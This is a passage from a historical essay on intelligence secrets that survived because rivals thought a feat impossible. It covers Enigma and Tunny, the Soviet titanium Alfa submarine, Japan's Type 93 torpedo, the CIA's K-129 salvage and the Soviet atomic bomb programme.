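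Ratcliff describes two other precautions. Reports to commanders often attributed the intelligence to "Boniface", an invented agent in German command offices. Anyone who captured or overheard such a report would have looked for a traitor, which the Germans were already inclined to do. Commanders could use the intelligence, codenamed Ultra, only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a fix on a radio signal, could serve as a cover story. That rule must sometimes have made them miss an opportunity.

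The fiction caused a problem because commanders did not always trust an agent. Meyer says the Allies had to tell users, especially the military commands, that the source was Enigma to get them to rely on it. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, the truth also helped with secrecy, since people who knew what the source was understood how much damage a lapse could do.

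The Germans came up with many of their explanations with little Allied help. When decrypts helped the British to find and sink the battleship Bismarck in 1941, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents. When the Allies steered convoys around waiting U-boats, the Germans credited British detection equipment. These were ordinary explanations, and a German officer could believe any of them without accusing his own service of years of failure.

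### The cipher that nobody doubted

The Allies had also broken Tunny, the German teleprinter cipher that they attacked with Colossus. Meyer says that German confidence in it never wavered, and he contrasts it with another teleprinter machine, which the British called Sturgeon. Sturgeon was much harder to break than Tunny, but after the British captured one in North Africa, the Germans warned that the enemy could decipher it and forbade sending secret messages on it. The Allies captured no Tunny machine until after the German surrender. Meyer concludes that German trust in a cipher depended more on whether it had been captured or read before than on any skilled assessment of its strength.

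Tunny had also given few clues that it was broken. Fewer than 50 British codebreakers knew what was being read, and decrypts came about a week after interception, usually too late for the sudden attacks that raised suspicion. Allied reports never named Tunny as a source, so a reader would assume everything came from Enigma.

Doubts about Enigma led the Germans to move some secrets to the Tunny teleprinter cipher. In 1943 the air force told its signals intelligence staff in northern Italy to send secret material by cipher teleprinter and to use Enigma only in exceptional cases. Late in the war General Gimmler, responsible for coordinating the security of all military ciphers, recommended couriers or the cipher teleprinter for the most secret matters. This was often good advice, because most teleprinter traffic ran on land lines that the British and Americans could not intercept, but sending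 it over radio links exposed long strategic messages to the Allies. Meyer suggested that codebreakers should always attribute their results to a cipher they cannot solve, so that after a leak the enemy would fix the wrong one.

### Overconfidence or unconfirmed suspicion?

Ratcliff blames the failure on German institutions and their assumptions. German cryptographers kept "a stubborn belief in Enigma's absolute security" despite considerable evidence against it, and their repeated inquiries confirmed what they already thought. Several agencies each guarded a separate piece of the problem. Ratcliff thinks Nazi ideology played only a minimal part. Kahn, in *Why Germany Lost the Code War*, also rejects the theory that Germany chose its codebreakers for political loyalty instead of ability. The Allies, by contrast, assigned teams to attack their own ciphers and look for mistakes.

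Meyer doubted that the Germans were complacent. Senior German cryptographers assured their interrogators that Enigma had been unbreakable, but he found less confidence in the wartime documents and among lower-ranking people. From 1943, he argued, the Germans behaved as if they knew that the Allies were making a large mechanised effort to break Enigma. They spread messages over many keys, moved traffic to cables, and sent the orders for the Ardennes offensive of 1944 by courier. In late 1942, General Martini, the air force's chief signal officer, had already called Enigma only 80 per cent secure and banned operational orders by radio. Meyer thought that the Germans suspected Enigma was broken, perhaps because of an incomplete leak, but never learned how the Allies did it.

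The documents support Meyer's claim that German officials doubted Enigma. They commissioned study after study and conceded by August 1944 that the army's machine could be solved, so they did not believe in Enigma's "absolute security". But Meyer's evidence that they knew of a huge Allied effort is thin. He took the army's interest in deciphering machines and betrayal as a sign that it had heard something about the Bombes, but the entries in its war diary could equally come from researchers working through a theoretical problem. Most of the measures he lists also make sense for someone who feared stolen keys. Spreading traffic over many keys limits the damage from one theft, and cables and couriers are sensible whatever an officer believes about a cipher.

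A better test is whether the Germans adopted changes that specifically defeated codebreaking. They had several available. A wheel with adjustable notches, which would have made the movement of the wheels unpredictable, was ready for production in February 1943. The Army Security Agency thought it would probably have ended daily reading of Enigma. The Germans put off the decision, according to Meyer, because they still considered the machine secure. They ordered 12,000 of the wheels only around the end of 1944, and the factory had not finished them when the war ended. A reflector that operators could rewire made the existing Bombes useless wherever the Germans used it properly. The air force partly adopted it, but the army found it too much trouble.

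This favours Ratcliff's reading for most of the war, though the problem was less that the experts lacked knowledge than that they lacked the power to act. Otto Buggisch, an army mathematician, listed five weaknesses of Enigma for his interrogators, who had told him nothing of the Allied success. The Army Security Agency remarked that fixing any one of them might have stopped the Allies from breaking the machine. Weierud and Zabell show that German mathematicians met resistance when they asked for changes. When specialists reported in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers could be solved, the signals staff replied that Germany had so far won all its battles using those ciphers. Weierud and Zabell also think that the German military could not imagine a government spending as much on codebreaking as Britain and the United States did. In the final year, suspicion had grown enough to bring the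 necessary orders, which is closer to Meyer's account.

Meyer gives another reason not to attribute the failure entirely to German character. The British navy was also reluctant to change its ciphers when it found in 1942–43 that the Germans were reading them. The British army, however, changed its systems after it captured a German listening unit and its records in North Africa. Meyer thinks organisations generally replace a cipher only after a shock of that kind. Germany had a comparable shock in 1939, but the captured decrypts were of messages sent before the war, and it had already changed the procedure it blamed. After that it received reports and rumours, but no decrypts of recent messages.

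### Silence until 1974

After the German surrender in 1945, Allied interrogators still did not tell German cryptographers what Bletchley Park had achieved. When Fricke asked whether the Allies had solved a particular German hand cipher, the interrogators said they could not answer.

In 1967 a Polish book claimed that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma before and during the war. According to Ratcliff, former German officers called the claim "wishful thinking" and historians did not pursue it. Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's codebreaking service, answered it in his 1970 history of German signals intelligence. He accepted that the Allies had seized machines from U-boats but denied that they could have read the messages regularly. He had talked to many former enemy specialists, who told him the naval cipher was secure. His service had also read Allied signals and seen no sign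 of such a success in them. Above all, he thought the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a triumph.

Bonatz's last argument assumed that victors would reveal such a success, so he took 25 years of silence as evidence that there was nothing to tell. But the British government had been keeping the secret on purpose. In 1974, *The Ultra Secret*, a book published with official approval, revealed that the Allies had read Enigma, and Germany's wartime cipher experts finally accepted it.

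## Which other secrets survived because rivals thought the feat impossible?

Most of the Germans who studied Enigma thought breaking it was possible but would take too many resources. In three other cases, experts told their own side that a rival's feat was impossible. American metallurgists denied for about nine years that the Soviet Union could build submarines with titanium hulls. In 1940 the US Navy's torpedo designers dismissed a report of a Japanese torpedo that later sank many of the Navy's ships. Soviet admirals judged that nobody could salvage the sunken submarine K-129, and in 1974 Soviet sailors watched the CIA's salvage operation without understanding what they saw.

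### The titanium submarine

In 1969 people walking along the River Neva in Leningrad saw a small, modern-looking submarine at the quay of the Sudomekh shipyard. American naval analysts first took it for a new diesel boat, because earlier diesel boats had come from the same assembly shed. Herb Lord, a senior submarine analyst, soon concluded that the submarine, which NATO called the Alfa, was nuclear-powered. *Unravelling a Cold War Mystery* (Thamm, 2007) describes the long argument that followed. Thamm, the US naval intelligence analyst who took over the case in 1978, was on the side that won.

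The boat was about 79 metres long and 3,700 tons submerged, making it the smallest nuclear attack submarine in the world. Its reserve buoyancy, the margin that helps a damaged boat stay afloat, was nearly 30 per cent, against 8 to 11 per cent in American boats. Near the assembly area, analysts saw a "highly reflective" section of pressure hull, the inner hull that withstands water pressure. Ordinary submarine steel turns almost black outdoors. Lord asked to see every report of shiny or strangely coloured submarine parts, and learned of similar pieces at Severodvinsk, a yard far to the north with a waterway link to Leningrad. He then searched years of old reports and found changes to the assembly halls, unusual railway wagons and a rise in Soviet output of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal.

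Lord concluded that the Soviets were building a class of submarines from titanium alloy. Titanium is stronger than steel and a third lighter, so a titanium boat can dive deeper. It is also harder to find with magnetic detectors. In 1971 the CIA published an analysis that supported him, concluding that the Soviets had learned to shape and weld heavy titanium plates after working on it for a long time.

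The objections looked sound. Welders have to shield titanium from the air, usually with argon. Most American experts accepted that the Soviets could weld small aircraft and missile parts inside sealed chambers, but thought it impossible to weld huge hull sections in a dirty shipyard. Thamm himself calls this view reasonable. Analysts also knew the Soviets as cautious builders who improved proven designs a little at a time and had kept the double hull long after the Americans found the single hull better. Soviet society punished failure, so a designer had little reason to gamble on a new metal. The Alfa also seemed to have automated controls and a reactor cooled by liquid metal, both of which the US Navy thought less safe than its own equipment.

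Lord argued his case for almost eight years and retired without persuading the Navy. In 1978 the CIA brought together intelligence analysts, naval engineers, metallurgists and submarine designers to discuss the puzzle. The great majority agreed that the shiny objects were submarine parts, and most were certain that they were not ordinary submarine steel. But many leading metallurgists thought that the Soviets probably could not bend, shape and weld thick titanium plates in a shipyard. One expert produced several dozen formulae from published work that he believed proved titanium alloys dissolve in sea water, though titanium resists sea water very well. A few people suggested that the Soviets had staged the evidence as disinformation, and that the parts were just covered in aluminium paint.

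The idea of a staged show was hard to refute with photographs, because a good fake would look the same in them. It was easier to test against other evidence, since paint would not explain why titanium production rose or why human sources kept describing trouble with titanium welds. Thamm and the CIA therefore screened several thousand reports for mentions of titanium, and photointerpreters taught human sources how to take more precise pictures.

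The same doubts arose over reports of the Alfa's small crew. Some sources put it at 15, others between 18 and 45. The staff of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, believed that nobody could operate a nuclear submarine with so few people and that automating so many vital functions was irresponsible. The reports were set aside for a while, although some Western navies had already automated their submarines with considerable success. In 1981 another passer-by on the Neva saw a sphere being lowered into the part of an Alfa that stands above the deck. Thamm recognised it as a copy of a West German rescue chamber, and an engineer calculated that it would hold 37 to 39 men.

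The doubters were right about how hard the work was. The first Alfa spent seven or eight years on the building slip instead of the usual one or two. During its sea trials, liquid metal coolant spilled from the reactor and wrecked the submarine, and sections of the boat later lay in open view on the quay at Sudomekh for many years. The Soviets still launched one Alfa from Sudomekh in 1974 and another from Severodvinsk in 1976.

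A later CIA panel of outside experts again mostly judged that the Soviets could not produce titanium hulls in series. This time naval intelligence overruled the experts, and Thamm briefed the Vice Chief of Naval Operations, who ordered the finding sent to the Navy at once. Thamm does not date the briefing, but he quotes a letter of 19 January 1979 in which the commander of the Naval Sea Systems Command credited the intelligence with saving $325 million in new torpedo designs. American sensors did not record an Alfa exceeding 40 knots under water until March 1979. If these dates are right, the Navy accepted the titanium hull before it had recorded that speed, on evidence accumulated since 1969.

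The delay caused no deaths, since the two navies never fought, but it harmed the U.S. Navy's planning. The Alfa could dive below the effective reach of American anti-submarine weapons, and for most of a decade the Navy did not accept that such a target existed. Finding out when it did saved the Navy the $325 million, but Thamm gives no figure for what it had already spent on weapons for slower and shallower targets.

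### The oxygen torpedo and a mistaken report

A torpedo needs oxygen to burn its fuel. Most navies supplied it as compressed air, which is mostly nitrogen, and the nitrogen left a visible trail of bubbles. With pure oxygen, a torpedo could go much further and leave almost no wake, but compressed oxygen is dangerous to handle. NavWeaps' *Torpedoes* reports that Japan began experiments with it in 1917 and gave up in 1918 because the generators kept exploding. The British and American navies had also experimented with oxygen and essentially abandoned it for similar reasons.

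In 1926 a Japanese naval lieutenant named Ōyagi Shizui was visiting Britain when he overheard that the torpedoes for the battleships Nelson and Rodney ran on oxygen. They actually used oxygen-enriched air, but his report led the Japanese navy to resume work on oxygen torpedoes at its factory in Kure, which built a successful all-oxygen torpedo in 1933.

The British feat that encouraged the Japanese had not happened, so a false report led to a real discovery. After 1918 the Japanese engineers could conclude from their exploding generators either that nobody could control compressed oxygen in a torpedo or that they had not yet found out how. Ōyagi's report supported the second explanation, which turned out to be correct, and it may have been enough to restart research in a navy that was already close to trying again.

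How much credit the report deserves is less certain. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) does not mention Ōyagi. Cox, the director of the US Navy's history office, writes that from the early 1920s the Japanese expected the American fleet to outnumber theirs in any war, and planned to wear it down with night torpedo attacks as it crossed the Pacific. He dates the work on the oxygen torpedo from the early 1920s to 1935, and says it involved extensive testing and several accidental explosions. A navy with such a strong reason to want a long-range torpedo might eventually have returned to oxygen without hearing a rumour.

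The result was the Type 93, which the Americans later nicknamed the Long Lance. It carried a 1,080-pound warhead and could travel 12 nautical miles at 50 knots, or 22 at 35 knots. Japanese ships usually fired it from 6 to 11 miles away, while American ships usually fired their own torpedoes from within 5.

In 1940 a Japanese volunteer told the US naval attaché in Tokyo about the new weapon. The Office of Naval Intelligence passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's torpedoes, and said it came from an "impeccable source". The Bureau dismissed it. Its officers believed that the Japanese could not have developed a better torpedo than the American one, and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use.

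The Bureau's confidence in its own torpedoes was misplaced. Because torpedoes were expensive and scarce, the US Navy never tested production torpedoes against an actual target before the war. In exercises, a camera replaced the exploder, a secret magnetic device meant to detonate the torpedo beneath the target's keel, and the Navy recorded a success if the torpedo passed under the ship. The Japanese, by contrast, fired live torpedoes at target ships throughout the 1930s. When American submarine captains reported in 1941 and 1942 that their torpedoes were missing or failing to explode, the Bureau first blamed the captains. In the summer of 1942, tests ordered by a submarine commander showed that the torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 of them. The exploders were faulty too, and American submarines did not have a fully reliable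 torpedo until early 1944. So the Bureau rejected the report partly because it trusted a weapon that it had never properly tested.

Allied ships first met the Type 93 in the Battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, when two Japanese cruisers that the Allies could not see sank the Dutch cruisers De Ruyter and Java. The first use of a weapon normally reveals it, but the Type 93 often went unrecognized because many victims never saw the ship that had fired. Some thought that a submarine had hit them, a natural conclusion for a captain who believed that no surface ship was within torpedo range. American forces learned what the torpedo could do only when they recovered intact examples after the Guadalcanal campaign in 1943, about three years after the report from Tokyo and a year after the first sinkings.

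By Cox's count, Type 93 torpedoes sank seven American cruisers, nine destroyers and the already abandoned aircraft carrier Hornet, as well as other Allied ships. More than 3,100 American sailors died. In most cases the crews thought they were out of range.

These figures cover the whole war, and disbelief cannot account for all of them. Captains who knew the torpedo's range would still have faced a very good weapon. Japanese crews had trained hard for night fighting, while the US Navy had cut back its night training after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923. The Navy had also removed the torpedo tubes from its cruisers to save weight. But Cox writes that the Navy drew up its tactics without appreciating Japanese capabilities, and some of those tactics suited the enemy well. American destroyers had orders to open fire with guns and save their torpedoes for large ships, and the Japanese aimed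 their torpedoes at the gun flashes. If the Navy had believed the 1940 report, it would have had more than a year before Pearl Harbor to reconsider those orders.

The Bureau was right that oxygen was dangerous. At the Battle of Midway, the Japanese cruiser Mikuma still had her torpedoes on board, and they exploded and destroyed her. The crew of her sister ship Mogami threw theirs overboard, and the ship survived a heavy bombing. Two years later, a single shell from an American escort carrier hit the torpedoes of the cruiser Chokai, and her crew had to scuttle her.

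### The submarine on the ocean floor

The Soviet admirals who read the anonymous warning about K-129 had good reason to think nobody could raise the submarine. The deepest ship salvaged until then was the American submarine Squalus, which the US Navy raised from 245 feet in 1939. K-129 lay at about 16,500 feet, 67 times as deep and deeper than the Titanic, which lies at 12,500 feet (ADST 2016). Salvage crews needed divers to pass cables or chains under a submarine, which limited them to a few hundred feet. In 1968 the US Navy was developing a better system, but it also relied on divers and would reach only about 1,000 feet. The heaviest object anyone was known to have raised from K-129's depth was a satellite package weighing several hundred pounds, while the section of submarine that the CIA wanted weighed up to 2,000 tons.

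The solution came from the oil industry. Drilling companies already lowered miles of pipe from ships that held their position without anchors. In 1970 Global Marine's research ship, the Glomar Challenger, pulled its drill out of a hole 10,000 feet down and then put a new bit into the same hole. The ship was working openly, under contract to the National Science Foundation, so much of the evidence that a ship could work precisely on the deep ocean floor was public, though it concerned drilling and had no obvious connection to salvage. According to Invention & Technology, even the CIA's team soon rejected the idea of hanging a claw from three miles of pipe, because it could not see how to handle that much pipe and thought it would weigh too much. Global Marine later persuaded the team otherwise.

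The Soviet admirals were mistaken about a project that the Americans themselves considered a gamble. Robarge recounts that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy, the deputy secretary of defense and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency all argued for stopping it because of its cost, the uncertain value of the intelligence and the diplomatic risk. In late 1972 the CIA's director persuaded President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to continue. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* of a meeting in June 1975, officials had given the first attempt a 50–50 chance of success.

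The CIA hid the claw by building it inside a covered barge. The ship, at more than 600 feet long, was too big to hide, so the CIA concealed its purpose with a cover story that the billionaire Howard Hughes was going to mine manganese nodules from the seabed. Newspapers around the world reported the story.

Captain Anatolyi Shtyrov, the deputy head of intelligence for the Soviet Pacific Fleet, noticed that ships connected with Global Marine kept coming to the same place. He told the fleet commander, who sent a ship to look. On 18 July 1974 the crew of the missile-tracking ship Chazhma photographed the Glomar Explorer from their deck and from a helicopter, and asked what it was doing. The Americans answered that they were testing deep-ocean mining equipment. The Soviet crew wished them all the best and left. A naval tug then watched for two weeks, sometimes from as close as 75 yards. It left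 on the evening of 6 August, minutes after the claw, holding a piece of K-129, had docked inside the Glomar Explorer.

The secret had other protection besides disbelief. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviets had searched for K-129 in 1968 without finding out where or why it sank, so they did not know that the American ship was above the wreck. But the ship was working close to the 40th parallel, along which the submarine had been due to sail, and the Soviet navy had the anonymous warning. Someone who thought the salvage possible could have connected these facts. Rear Admiral Viktor Dygalo, who had commanded K-129's division, later said that lifting the submarine had "seemed to us something unreal, fantastic", and compared it to a flight to the Moon. He also praised the American disinformation. His remarks suggest that the cover story and the disbelief reinforced each other, because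 a mining ship was an ordinary explanation and a salvage seemed absurd.

The protection lasted through the CIA's five years of preparation and the ship's month over the wreck. It had ended by December 1974. At a party for foreign naval attachés, a Soviet officer told an American that his side knew about the attempt and warned that going back would mean war. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviets probably heard rumours from the Los Angeles police, who were investigating a burglary at one of Hughes's companies. American newspapers reported the story in February and March 1975.

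William Colby told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the United States Intelligence Board* that the Board expected to gain cipher equipment, nuclear warheads and a ballistic missile from the Soviet submarine. Most of the submarine broke away during the lift, and only 38 feet of the bow came up, with two nuclear torpedoes and a few documents. Invention & Technology calls this a thin return on about $500 million. But in June 1975 Kissinger told President Ford, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that what the CIA had recovered was of great significance. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable the recovery was, because the CIA's declassified history leaves out what the agency learned from the wreck, according to the National Security Archive.

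### Why the experts judged wrongly

An expert's failed attempt is evidence only about the methods he tried. American metallurgists knew how to weld titanium in sealed chambers, and Soviet admirals knew about salvage with cables and divers. Both groups were right that those methods would not work on this scale, but they wrongly assumed that their rival would use the same ones. The rival may have spent years on another method, as the Soviet shipyards did, or borrowed one from a different industry, as the CIA did.

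In the two American cases, the experts also tended to assume that nobody could do what their own navy would refuse to do. The Bureau of Ordnance thought oxygen too dangerous, and Rickover's staff thought it irresponsible to run a nuclear submarine with a tiny crew. Both judgements of risk were defensible, since Japan lost cruisers to its own torpedoes and the first Alfa's reactor failed. But a navy that expects to face a larger fleet may accept accidents that a stronger navy would not. The danger of a feat is therefore weak evidence about whether a rival has achieved it, unless one also knows how much danger the rival will tolerate.

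Who assessed the evidence also mattered. The Bureau of Ordnance was judging a report that a rival had made a better torpedo than its own. Rickover's staff and the rest of the US submarine community welcomed the metallurgists' doubts about the Alfa and, in Thamm's account, could not accept that the Soviets might mass-produce such an advanced boat. The people who took the evidence seriously were mostly intelligence officers, who had no product to defend. A Soviet intelligence officer likewise got ships sent to the Glomar Explorer. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and intelligence officers have their own temptation to find threats. But they were also judging whether their sources were reliable, while engineers were judging whether the claim was plausible.

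The rivals had information about all three secrets. The Soviets fitted out the Alfa beside a public riverbank, and the CIA's ship was famous. Japan tried much harder to keep its secret, and its torpedo crews were so guarded that most of their shipmates didn't know the "secondary air tank" held oxygen. Yet before the war the US Navy had a good description of the weapon from a source it trusted. Each case also had an ordinary explanation available: paint for the Alfa, a submarine attack for the torpedo, and mining for the ship. Only the CIA had made up the explanation itself. The Soviets may never have known that American experts were explaining away the evidence about the Alfa.

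These cases are not a fair sample of expert disbelief. When experts dismiss a false rumour, the dismissal does no damage and few people write about it. Those who doubted the Alfa may have been right to doubt many other Soviet wonder weapons. The three cases show that disbelief can protect a secret that rivals have the evidence to uncover, but they do not show how often it does.

### What happened once the rival believed

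The CIA needed Soviet disbelief for one operation and could not rely on it again afterward. A Soviet tug later posted over the wreck was enough to stop a second salvage, called Matador, which was meant to collect the part of K-129 that had fallen back. The engineers rated their chances as very high, much better than in 1974, but Kissinger told Ford that another vessel could disable the recovery system just by coming too close or bumping the ship. Ford ended the project in June 1975. The Soviets could have stopped the first salvage in the same way had they believed the note at their embassy, because the Glomar Explorer was unarmed and American warships were days away.

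Disbelief about the Alfa lasted much longer, and it helped the Soviets more because new torpedoes that could hit a faster and deeper submarine took years to develop. Every year of doubt delayed the American response. Once the US Navy accepted that the Alfa was real, it designed new torpedoes rather than building its own titanium submarine. Titanium cost three to five times as much as steel, and using it would have meant retraining shipyard workers and rebuilding construction halls. If the Navy had believed Lord in 1969, it would probably have started on the torpedoes sooner and kept building submarines out of steel.

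## What happened once a feat had been shown to be possible?

The US Navy responded to the Alfa with torpedoes because it didn't want a titanium submarine. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, however, the Soviet Union wanted its own atomic bomb, and it tested one on 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need about twenty years. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could work, but they also had help from spies, an official American history of the bomb programme and uranium from occupied Germany. Historians can only partly separate the effects of these factors.

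### The news reaches Farm Hall

On the evening of the bombing, the British were holding ten German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house fitted with hidden microphones. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, published by German History in Documents and Images, records their reactions. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover fission, had thought a bomb would not be possible for another twenty years. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. The British officer in charge reported that the physicists suspected a bluff to make Japan surrender.

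The German physicists accepted that a bomb was physically possible. According to Gottstein, Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that one was feasible in principle but would take many years. He thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too. The Germans who judged Enigma too laborious to break made much the same mistake. Physics Today's *Bomb Apologetics* notes that the physicists also believed they were far ahead of the Allies, so they had little reason to think someone else had solved a problem they had put off.

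Hints had reached them before. Weizsäcker recalled a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric in America. About a year before Hiroshima, someone from the German Foreign Office told Heisenberg that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and asked whether this was possible. Heisenberg answered "No", by his own account with complete conviction.

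The official announcement at nine o'clock convinced the German physicists that the Americans had built an atomic bomb, and they began at once to work out how. Paul Harteck suggested a hundred thousand mass spectrographs, instruments that sort atoms by weight, at perhaps a hundred dollars each. Karl Wirtz guessed at diffusion or photochemistry. They already knew most of the possible methods and were astonished mainly by the scale, which Heisenberg put at 180,000 workers. He said the physicists would not have had "the moral courage" in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men. Later that night he wondered what Stalin was thinking, and said Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau could build a bomb too. Hahn disagreed because he thought the Americans and British were vastly better at separating isotopes.

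The prisoners disagreed about what they had believed. Erich Bagge recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which everyone said the work must be done. Weizsäcker thought half had been against it. Harteck said 90 per cent had spoken against it because they did not understand it. Physics Today describes their later explanation, that they had kept the bomb from Hitler, as self-serving. Their first remarks are better evidence because the prisoners had not yet had time to agree on a story. Germany had surrendered three months earlier, so what they learned that evening could not affect its actions.

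### What the missing articles told Flerov

Soviet physicists had begun to suspect an American bomb project years before, partly because nuclear research had disappeared from American journals. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron striking it. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Flerov's, later recalled that the complete lack of an American response to the discovery helped to convince the Soviets, in a remark that JF Ptak Science Books quotes from a book by the American physicist Herbert York. In 1942 Flerov, then a Red Army lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that the Americans were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin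 to urge a Soviet programme.

The Americans had been open about the censorship. TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that *The Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Thinner journals were weak evidence of a bomb project, because physicists in every country at war had left their research for other military work. Soviet nuclear research had largely stopped for that reason in 1941. The disappearance of one subject soon after its most exciting discovery was a stronger clue. If this had a 90 per cent chance of happening with a secret bomb project and a 30 per cent chance without one, someone who had thought such a project 25 per cent likely would raise the probability to 50 per cent.

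Flerov could infer from this that able people thought a bomb worth pursuing, though not that they had succeeded. Publishing would also have been dangerous. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a paper on calculating critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. He had wondered whether he should. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it in 1941 to calculate that about 10 kilograms would be enough for a bomb. To avoid both dangers, the Americans would have had to keep publishing harmless papers on nuclear physics while withholding the useful ones.

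It is uncertain how much Flerov's letter achieved, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, because better information was arriving at about the same time. In July 1941 a British government committee had reported that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent got the committee's MAUD Report to Moscow by October. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says the Soviet leaders did nothing with it because the German army was driving towards Moscow and a weapon that was years away could not help. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also found his British spies' information so good that he suspected a trap.

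Many Soviet scientists had also been sceptical. In February 1941 Victor Maslov tried to persuade the defence commissar to begin a military nuclear programme. The summary of *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) describes this as a final attempt, made despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. The intelligence changed minds among the few who saw it. On 28 September 1942, after reports of German work had arrived by another route, Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, read the MAUD Report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

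### From laboratory to crash programme

For the next three years Soviet leaders had excellent information and used little of it. By the Nuclear Museum's count, the wartime project employed about twenty physicists and a small staff. In 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Beria to plead for more support. The project moved faster after Beria took it over at the end of that year, but Holloway estimates that at most about a thousand people were working on it in early 1945. In May, the month Germany surrendered, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more.

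By then Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had supplied details of the plutonium bomb. Soviet agents also reported that the Americans would test one in July and expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet officials who were there recalled in their memoirs that Stalin spoke of speeding up the Soviet project. But Holloway has found no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to bomb Japan, and no sign that he brought forward his own attack on Japan while at Potsdam. After Hiroshima he moved the attack forward by 48 hours.

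On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria and made the project a high-priority industrial effort, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country. Yet by 1951, according to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

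Stalin learned little about feasibility from the demonstration, since his scientists already believed a bomb could be built and his spies had described it. He did learn that the weapon worked, that it was more destructive than he had expected, and that the Americans would use it. In the terms of the search model, the demonstration raised his estimate of the prize more than his belief that a bomb was feasible. Holloway writes that Stalin did not expect war soon, but feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the peace settlement.

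The end of the war complicates this account, because peace freed workers and materials at almost the same moment. But peace alone probably would not have been enough, since in May 1945, with Germany beaten, the project's leaders were still asking for only a somewhat larger laboratory.

### The forecasts

Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American officials' predictions of how long the lead would last. Groves made three in three months. In September 1945 he told the War Department that Russia would need about ten years with normal peacetime effort. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, they would need fifteen to twenty years, "more likely the latter".

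| Forecaster | When | Forecast for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | about 1955 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| Kurchatov | early in the crash programme | 1947 |
| Actual test | | August 1949 |

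In 1948 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time. At a hearing in 1954 he called this "a bad guess". The CIA last repeated its forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. In 1946 it had forecast a range of 1950 to 1953, so later analysis had narrowed the forecast without making it more accurate.

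Gordin points out that people with more access to secrets generally predicted a longer wait for the Soviet bomb. Groves knew, as most other forecasters did not, that his organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. The physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them as capable as the scientists at Los Alamos. The physicists' forecasts were closer, but Gordin denies that their reasoning was better. The obstacles Groves named, uranium and ruined industry, were the ones that slowed the Soviets most. Groves missed that Stalin could force a starving country to build a nuclear industry and could strip factories from eastern Europe.

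Groves also thought the feat was possible, but not for this opponent. Kurchatov erred in the other direction, by about as much as Bethe and Seitz. The test shocked Washington, even though Moscow had expected it two years earlier.

### What the demonstration contributed and what the spies did

The spies' clearest contribution was the bomb's design. Plutonium has a high rate of spontaneous fission, so a simple bomb that fires one piece of it into another would blow itself apart too early. The Americans had to invent implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a plutonium core. Fuchs told the Soviets about both the problem and the solution, and gave them a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet scientists could not have found the problem themselves until they had a working reactor to make plutonium, and their first one started up in December 1946. Khariton, who led the design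 work, told Holloway that the Soviets copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to be quick.

The demonstration and the espionage were more useful together. Beria feared that the stolen design was a plant, but the Americans had now exploded a bomb of that kind over Nagasaki. Khariton's team still checked every detail. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. Russians have argued bitterly over how much credit the spies deserve. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway writes that this dispute reflects a worry that Russia can catch up only by borrowing from the West.

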